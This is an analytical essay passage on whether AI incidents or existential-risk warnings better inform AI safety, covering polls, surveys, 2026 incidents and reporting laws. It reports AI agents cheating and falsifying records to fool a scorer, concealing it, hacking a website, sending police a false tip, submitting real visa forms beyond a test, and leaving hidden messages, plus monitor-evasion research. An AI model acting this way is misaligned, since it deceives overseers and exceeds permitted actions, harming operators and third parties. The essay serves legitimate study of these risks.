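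The wider search is good evidence that Anthropic's records do not contain dozens of similar attacks. It found the four known incidents again, but this is a limited test of its thoroughness, because a search that missed one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time. Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like, which probably made them easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of failure.

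The models also had not tried to hide evidence of what they did, so the search can't show how well Anthropic would find the actions of a model that did try. Any count of incidents has the same weakness. In Google's faulty training run, for example, a count of the shortcuts the model mentioned in its reasoning would probably have fallen while the model was taking more of them. If more capable models are better at concealment, a count will miss more of the cases that matter most for existential risk.

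People can also overlook a failure that nobody has hidden. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters around its models. The gap affected the company's assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. During those months, a lack of recorded incidents would have been less reassuring than it seemed.

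### Harms that never become an incident

Some harms may build up so slowly that there is no event to count. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) introduced the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a long history of AI use. They think this happens when safety assessors concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. Their criticism therefore applies both to people who work from incidents and to people who put existential risk first.

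In one example, a user repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, offers a plausible interpretation and contains nothing forbidden. Over many conversations, though, the assistant may keep confirming the user's account and learn which explanations the user accepts, until the user finds it hard to consider any other. A reviewer who checked the replies one by one might approve them all.

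Li and colleagues give several reasons why people miss such harms. No single moment attracts attention, and a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no record that an investigator could inspect. Causes are also hard to separate. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already lonely. To measure the harm, researchers also have to decide which outcome to study, for how long and compared with what, whereas a test of single replies can use a list of forbidden content.

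Users noticed the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update because it was so extravagant. A model that flattered people only slightly might do more harm over several years, even if nobody thought any single reply was worth reporting.

This is a strong argument for following users over time, but weak evidence that AI is already causing serious harm of this kind. Li and colleagues present the assistant as an illustration and do not claim that such conversations are typical. Their comparison with social media is also inconclusive. In one study they cite, greater social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some adolescents, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. Repeated use can also help people. Other studies they mention found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. Li and colleagues want slow harms to receive sustained attention alongside existential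 threats, but don't claim that the two are equally severe.

### What a record with few disasters can support

A record without a disaster limits how common disasters can be. Statisticians use a rough guide called the rule of three, which says that if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its chance in each trial is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. A company whose agents had completed a million tasks without a disaster could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below three per million. But if its agents did 100 million tasks the next year, a rate at that limit would produce about 300 disasters.

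The rule also assumes that next year's agents and tasks will resemble this year's. Whether that is reasonable depends on why there has been no disaster so far. In METR's October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

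The absence of AI catastrophes so far is much less informative about future models if current models are too weak to cause one. A model that weak will not cause a catastrophe whatever it is inclined to do, just as someone who has never driven a car has never crashed one. The record therefore can't be used to tell whether a weak model is well or badly aligned, and the difference will matter once models are strong enough to cause a catastrophe.

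The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their own review as relatively lightweight, and they assessed only the evidence and argument in Anthropic's internal version of the report, without a wide investigation of their own.

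Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the company's experience with earlier models as one reason for thinking that its models have no severe, hidden misalignment. The report also lists ways this assessment could be wrong. Models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, and their capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow. A sudden change would weaken the argument from experience, because the earlier models would no longer be a good guide.

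The limits on AI capability seem to be becoming less reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concerns the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An incident count might not have revealed this, because a model can become much better at research without causing an incident.

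## Whether worry about one risk reduces worry about another

The attention claim combines two opposite complaints: that talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms, and that smaller scandals draw concern away from extinction. Incident counts can't settle either complaint, because both are about how people respond. Researchers have tested the first in experiments on individual readers. The evidence about institutions, and about the second complaint, is much weaker.

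### What extinction headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered the experiments by recording their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

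Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate dangers, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They realised that this "capability" question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third experiment they used all three questions.

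If extinction talk distracts people, those who read the extinction headlines should have rated immediate risks lower than the control group did. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines in points. "Significant" means the result passed the usual 5% test after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
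| Capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (significant) | not asked | +0.25 (significant) |
| Capability to cause existential risks (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 (significant) | not asked | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
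| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines had the intended effect, though it was modest. An average rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not moving. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses. Even if all were false, three or four would be expected to pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance.

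Only one result supports the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. Perhaps misinformation looks less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the drop did not recur when the researchers repeated the question in the larger third experiment. That experiment's figures are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

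In the first experiment, however, the extinction headlines also made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm, which suggests that worry about one risk may increase worry about another. This fits the argument of the online essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, though the effect was weaker in the third experiment. People in the third experiment also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, and rated the two about equal in impact.

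The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, and months of news coverage could have a different effect. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

### Budgets, news and regulators

Talk of extinction could distract institutions from current harms even if it doesn't distract the public, because institutions have limited staff and money. Many critics of such talk are mainly worried about institutions.

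Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, both in 2023, prioritized speculative catastrophes over well-documented harms. They call the result a "visibility gap". To show what was missing, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, including bias, misinformation and unreliable performance.

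The review is good evidence that researchers had documented many harms before the summit. It is weak evidence that talk of extinction distracted governments from those harms, because Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not measure how much time, money or staff governments gave to each kind of risk. They also attribute the gap to private interests, geopolitical priorities and unequal power. If they are right, governments might have neglected the same harms without any talk of extinction.

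Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, blames the companies more directly. He notes that a 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. By September 2023, he writes, the Commission's president was repeating the extinction warning, and she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the warning caused the weakening, and companies had other ways to lobby against a law they disliked.

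*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) replies that AI company leaders held these fears before they had companies to protect. Dario Amodei, for example, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013. That is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the fear to avoid regulation. But it is weak evidence about how the warnings affect regulators, because a sincere warning can distract them as easily as a cynical one.

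In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assessed each premise of the distraction argument and found it largely unsupported. According to this argument, talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect had happened, whether extinction talk had caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. They thought, for instance, that ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the surge in investment.

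They also cite search data and continued funding for AI ethics organisations as signs that interest in present harms had held steady or grown. As for the summit, they say that international meetings naturally focus on global problems, just as climate summits focus more on warming than on habitat loss. Risto Uuk, a co-author, is not neutral, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would do little good.

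Steady or growing interest in AI's present harms doesn't settle whether warnings of extinction distract from them, because interest in AI as a whole was growing too. Suppose a government spends £10 million a year studying AI risks, all of it on present harms. After warnings of extinction, it spends £40 million a year, £15 million of it on present harms. Spending on present harms has risen by half, but their share of the budget has fallen from 100% to 38%. Neither figure shows whether the warnings distracted the government, because that depends on what it would have spent on present harms without them.

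News coverage is easier to check. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) ranks the kinds of risk in a sample of AI coverage from around the world. Societal risks came first, and existential risks came fifth of six, ahead of environmental ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which uses a different classification, found that the press emphasised socioeconomic and environmental risks. The emphasis differed between countries and, in the United States, between outlets of different political leanings. Neither result fits the idea that coverage of extinction had crowded out coverage of present harms. However, both studies came out before the events of 2026, and coverage may have changed a good deal since.

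### What incidents do to worry about extinction

There is little direct evidence on the opposite complaint. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come close to testing it, because one group read only about immediate risks, but the article's text gives effect sizes only for the extinction headlines. The immediate risks were also mostly social harms, such as biased decisions, and reading about those may affect people quite differently from reading about agents that hacked a company.

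Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that worked on the paper. Their research can help campaigners choose a message, but it doesn't test whether worry about one risk reduces worry about another. A message about jobs can win more support than one about extinction without making anyone less afraid of extinction.

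Polls can at least show whether fear of extinction fell after the Hugging Face attack and the other incidents that companies disclosed in July 2026. The polls below show no sign of a general fall. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares American opinion in 2023 and September 2026:

| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | September 2026 |
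|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

These figures count against a strong version of the complaint, but they can't isolate the effect of the incidents. Three years passed between the two polls, and worry could have risen to 70% by June 2026 and then dropped. The political split also suggests that something besides the incidents affected how worried people were, since liberals and conservatives could read about the same attack. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

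Other polls from that September found widespread fear. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on the same day as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which put the share at about two thirds, and both may describe the same poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

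Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. Worry about misuse can include extinction as well as present harms, because a person could use AI to make a biological weapon, which Swoboda and colleagues count among the routes to extinction. People can also fear extinction without supporting a ban. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

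All these September polls came after the July incidents, but also during or after a wave of resignations and public warnings by AI researchers. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the incidents and warnings together moved a once-abstract risk to the centre of public debate. This is plausible, and if it is right, the incidents drew attention to extinction rather than away from it. But because of their timing, the polls can't show how much the incidents and the warnings each contributed.

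A better comparison would use two polls with identical questions, one from just before July and one from just after. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed American voters in June, so its questions would be a good starting point. An experiment would be better still. Researchers could give one group an account of the Hugging Face attack, a second a general warning about extinction, a third both, and a fourth neither. They could then ask everyone to divide a fixed budget between the two problems, both immediately and a month later. They should also vary how the account ends, because near misses can reassure people when nobody gets hurt.

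### What AI researchers think

AI researchers know more about the technology than the public does, and their answers also depend heavily on the question. In 2024 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, publishing the results in 2026. Alexander reports that more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the same survey, 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

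The respondents were mostly academics with no company affiliation, so the result is hard to explain as marketing. But presenting at a conference doesn't make someone good at forecasting, and the people who answer such a survey may differ from those who ignore it. If, hypothetically, 15% of the researchers invited to a survey replied and half of those gave extinction a chance of 10% or more, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on what the others think. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, but a large number of respondents doesn't remove this uncertainty.

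Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how an earlier survey in the same series framed its question about extinction. Half the respondents to that survey put the chance of such an outcome at 5% or more.

A team at University College London avoided that problem by asking an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in industry, universities and government in more than 90 countries. The team sorted thousands of written answers by hand. RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports the team's conclusion that the survey "suggests not".

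A single person could easily give both surveys' answers, even though they seem contradictory. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and is certain that AI will spread misinformation might well name misinformation as the biggest worry. Grace and colleagues asked how likely researchers think one outcome is, while the open question records what comes to mind first and tends to understate concerns that people don't rank first. Neither survey is evidence that a researcher must choose between the two worries.

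Both surveys came before July 2026. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This suggests that unease is common in the field, but it doesn't show a rise since 2024, because researchers were asked about policy this time and for a probability in the earlier survey. The result also combines people who want a slower pace with people who want a halt. As with the 2024 survey, researchers who were already alarmed may have been more willing to reply.

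### Which premises divide the camps

If worry about one risk doesn't necessarily reduce worry about another, the camps may disagree for some other reason. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for that reason in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into five kinds of premises: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and values. They then used the models to compare optimists with pessimists and mark where their premises were incompatible.

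On existential risk, 82% of the paired conclusions contradicted each other, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. So optimists and pessimists about extinction do disagree, mainly about forecasts and cause and effect, and rarely about current facts. Values and definitions mattered more in the debate about AI companions, where one guest might accept that a chatbot reduces loneliness but deny that this counts as human connection.

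The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of AI. They disagree about how quickly it will become more capable and whether people will be able to recover from its failures. LeCun expects people to develop AI gradually and find countermeasures as problems appear, as they did with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and compares controlling them forever to building a perpetual motion machine.

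Podcast guests are not a fair sample of either camp. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the guest left unstated and the language models supplied, and two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. Koçak and colleagues also analysed only what guests said, which may differ from their real reasons. Still, their result helps explain why the Hugging Face attack did not end the argument. LeCun and Yampolskiy could accept every fact in the investigators' report and still disagree about whether people could recover from a similar failure by a much stronger model. An experiment testing whether repairs keep working as models improve would bear more directly on their dispute than another account of an attack.

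## What companies and governments did after incidents and after general warnings

The response of companies and governments in 2026 is a more practical test of the attention claim than any poll, because that year they faced both incidents and general warnings. In July, the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, and an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" came out. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Dario Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing AI development.

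The record can't show whether the incidents or the general warnings had more effect, because everyone heard about both within about three months and the people who gave the warnings used the incidents as evidence. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the incidents and an apparent acceleration in AI progress had together convinced a number of researchers and industry leaders that AI development should slow down soon.

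Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, linked an incident to a general warning in testimony to a Senate subcommittee, so a senator who acted on it would be responding to both (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said that the swarm that attacked Hugging Face was about a thousand strong, and that companies that automated AI research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. He guessed that there was a 50% chance of such automation by the end of 2028.

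Amodei had earlier written that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. If the incidents supplied that evidence, they deserve some of the credit for whatever the essay achieved. But earlier warnings may also have affected how people understood the incidents. Fortune (2026) pointed out that safety researchers had predicted such incidents for years and that people had often dismissed the predictions. Without them, even fewer people might have seen the attack as more than a security lapse.

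Some responses had also begun before July. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 400 people that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held on 14 May because of an earlier federal directive. The content of a response is therefore often better evidence of its cause than its date is. A rule that bans agents from leaving each other messages almost certainly comes from an incident, whereas someone could write a ban on superintelligence from the general argument alone.

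### What the companies changed

By that test, most of the repairs at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were responses to incidents. OpenAI's stronger isolation, Anthropic's live monitors and AISI's new limits on internet access each dealt with a fault that investigators had found.

The training slowdowns are harder to classify. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for what it does. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that by late September OpenAI had paused training for a second time since July. A pause is a broader response than a new filter because it also delays failures that nobody has thought of.

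OpenAI still launched a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, eight days after it published its findings about the attack. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor and much more capable than earlier ones, and that it had left some employees "deeply concerned".

OpenAI also let outsiders attack its defences. METR announced in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks trying to get around the company's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. The test was useful because OpenAI's claim that its monitors would have caught the July attack concerned agents that were not trying very hard to evade them. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March, so companies did not need a public disaster to accept this kind of test.

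Companies were slower to tell people what had happened. Irwin reported that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board. OpenAI officials learned of it weeks before Reuters made it public in September. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so a shorter deadline for reporting known incidents would have helped little.

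### What governments did

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

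Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Critics thought the bill's shutdown power could be abused. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, said the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". Six other House members proposed a second bill at about the same time, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. They wanted independent auditors, accredited by the Department of Commerce, to audit the security of the most powerful models.

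The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that a House subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI and that a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Telling the company to preserve its records matters because AI companies can delete, within weeks, the records an investigator needs. But the Senate was in recess until 14 September, and Congress passed neither bill that summer.

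On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the July test. He called the attack "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious effort to cheat and conceal it. He also told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had actually observed (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

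Much of the hearing was about who should pay for damage. The chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted AI developers to pay for any damage their systems caused. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing laws might already apply, including those against unfair or deceptive practices. But criminal law usually requires proof of human intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts without instructions. Ohm therefore suggested strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, when agents kill or injure someone or damage critical infrastructure. A legal group had sued OpenAI the day before the hearing. The group asked for a court order to keep the company and its agents out of other people's computers, but did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

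The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal law on unfair and deceptive practices, opened its own inquiry. But two experts quoted by Common Dreams had pointed out that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack. They wanted a federal body that could compel testimony and examine the systems involved.

The White House acted after a much less serious incident. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form as part of a test, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a department website. The department processed none of the applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a new White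 House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Within days the task force had put an official in charge of designing a reporting process.

The visa forms may have had this effect because the government itself had received them. Three months of incidents, warnings and hearings may also have prepared officials to act, so that almost any new incident would have been enough.

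The day after the task force's first formal meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) Several of its ten practices match faults from the summer's incidents. Under the guidance, developers should restrict agents' messages to approved channels, state the limits of each task clearly, and route any network access through a monitored gateway. They should also watch for ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored, which applies both to the attack that had already happened and to the hidden copies that Cotra fears.

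Other governments wanted to share information across borders. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which could make either country less likely to mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Wong said lessons from serious incidents should not stay inside one country or company.

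### What companies have to report

Most of these arrangements are voluntary or only proposed. The two best-known laws that require reports, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, apply mainly after someone has been harmed.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) concludes that each of the four categories requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights.

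SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

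| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | A graduated schedule | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only some cases of deception |
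| US federal guidance | An agent's significant uninstructed breach of its operator's limits | None, since it is voluntary | Covered |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) is the source for the California deadlines and also reports that New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's definition. An earlier version of that act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains the European deadlines. A 2026 amendment extended the graduated schedule, but the separate duty on the most powerful general-purpose models still has no fixed period.

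The Hugging Face attack, the most closely studied AI incident of the year, shows how much these definitions leave out. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities, but that California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Nobody had died or been injured, so the deception clause was the only obvious ground for requiring a report. The agents had falsified records, but mostly to fool an automatic scorer, and a company could argue that this did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe.

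Waiting for harm before reporting also fails when the developer can't see the harm. *Designing escalation criteria* gives the example of a model that helps someone with a weapon. The developer can see the conversation but may never learn whether anyone used the advice. The paper recommends reporting before harm if there is little time to intervene, if severe and irreversible harm is likely, and if nobody can see both the danger and its results.

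The federal guidance is much closer to what accident research recommends. It defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The note an OpenAI agent left for other agents in May would probably qualify, even if OpenAI had decided it was too minor to be an incident. But the definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directs, so an attack through the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot would count as an ordinary security problem.

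Companies also have a reason not to report candidly. Hoefer points out that a useful report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Confidential reporting to NASA eased this problem in American aviation. GovAI recommends that AI reporting rules also cover near misses and encourage early, candid reports.

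Lawmakers could still change these rules considerably. The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in Congress, would replace state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including California's SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad. At the end of November, though, companies still decided what to report, when and how, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*.

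### How people received the general warnings

The warnings of July to September led to more hearings and proposals than binding rules. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most far-reaching proposal, a ban on building systems that surpass human cognition and performance. An opinion article in Common Dreams supported the intent of the ban but called on Congress to also limit what agents may do, because those limits would be easier to enforce and would apply to existing systems.

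Coxon was among the former AI company researchers who testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that they feared a loss of control, and that one compared the industry's safety fixes to duct tape that would fall off later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that nobody can estimate the probability reliably, but it gives little reason for confidence.

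Few politicians at the Senate hearing dismissed the danger, but they disagreed about whether the United States could risk slowing down. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place". Joni Ernst, a Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but no pause, because she did not expect China to pause. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, found it implausible that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Another investigation of an American company would do little to settle this dispute about how China was likely to behave.

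Other people questioned the motives or judgement of those giving the warnings. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on outside evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has long supported work on existential risk. Some critics said that METR had found what it was looking for. This criticism is a reason to check METR's interpretations and a good reason to have investigators with different views. It casts much less doubt on the counts of agents and messages, which OpenAI could have disputed.

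One episode suggests that a real incident can persuade people who doubted similar events when they were presented as a scenario. Before the investigators could discuss what they had seen at OpenAI, Ryan Greenblatt described a toned-down version as fiction, and it sounded outlandish. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later learned that the details were based on real events and admitted he had been too sceptical. This is only one case, and Patel already knew the subject well.

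### Whether the attack worked as a warning shot

People who want an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence have published conditions for an effective warning shot. The event has to be sudden and surprising, make a strong impression, and happen while there is still time to act. People have to attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development as a result. Someone also needs to have a suitable policy ready.

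The attack easily meets the condition about attribution, because OpenAI said publicly that its own agents were responsible. An AI-assisted pandemic could be harder to attribute, because investigators might never establish where the germ came from or whether a chatbot had helped to design it. But people can attribute an attack to AI and still blame only the weak isolation around the AI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

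The attack can't have greatly changed the views of researchers who had predicted something like it, but it should have surprised people who had thought such warnings far-fetched. Some commentators instead said afterwards that anyone should have expected agents to behave this way. If they are right, that is a reason to expect more of this behaviour. Each later incident may also have made the next seem more normal.

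The evidence that the attack turned people against further development is weakest. In the September polls, Americans wanted a slowdown but not a halt. OpenAI paused some training and then released a stronger model. The attack also gave companies a reason to buy AI for defence. Nobody was hurt, and most people never noticed any disruption, so the attack probably made less of an impression than a fuel shortage or a blackout would have. It was a partial success as a warning shot, since it clearly made action easier to propose, but there is little sign that it made a halt likely.

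Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a disaster persuades only people who already understand what it would mean. She imagines an AI that controls machines in intensive care units killing several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have accepted another explanation or lost interest. Some of those who accept the truth debate end-of-life care instead of AI.

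Elmore contrasts this with her own reaction to ChatGPT. She knew enough about linguistics and computing to understand what it meant that a machine could hold a conversation, and within months she had left her job to found PauseAI US. She advises teaching people about the danger in general terms before anything happens, since nobody knows which scenario to prepare them for. That makes general warnings useful to people who focus on incidents, because a public that has never heard of misalignment may see an incident as only a software fault.

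The Hugging Face attack supports part of this. Its cause was clear within days, unlike in Elmore's hospitals, but people still drew the conclusions they were inclined to draw. Lieu and Moran thought it showed a need for emergency powers, which Charles thought it was a pretext for. But "only" is too strong. The White House task force demanded disclosure after an incident that involved nothing worse than unwanted visa forms, and officials can want to know when an agent contacts their department without having a full theory of AI risk.

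Political scientists who study "focusing events", sudden events that draw attention to a problem, would add that the attention soon fades and that people with a proposal ready can use it while it lasts. The kill-switch bill fits this pattern, since two days is very little time to draft a new federal power from scratch. Elmore accepts that such moments exist but objects to waiting for them instead of preparing.

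### Narrow repairs and larger risks

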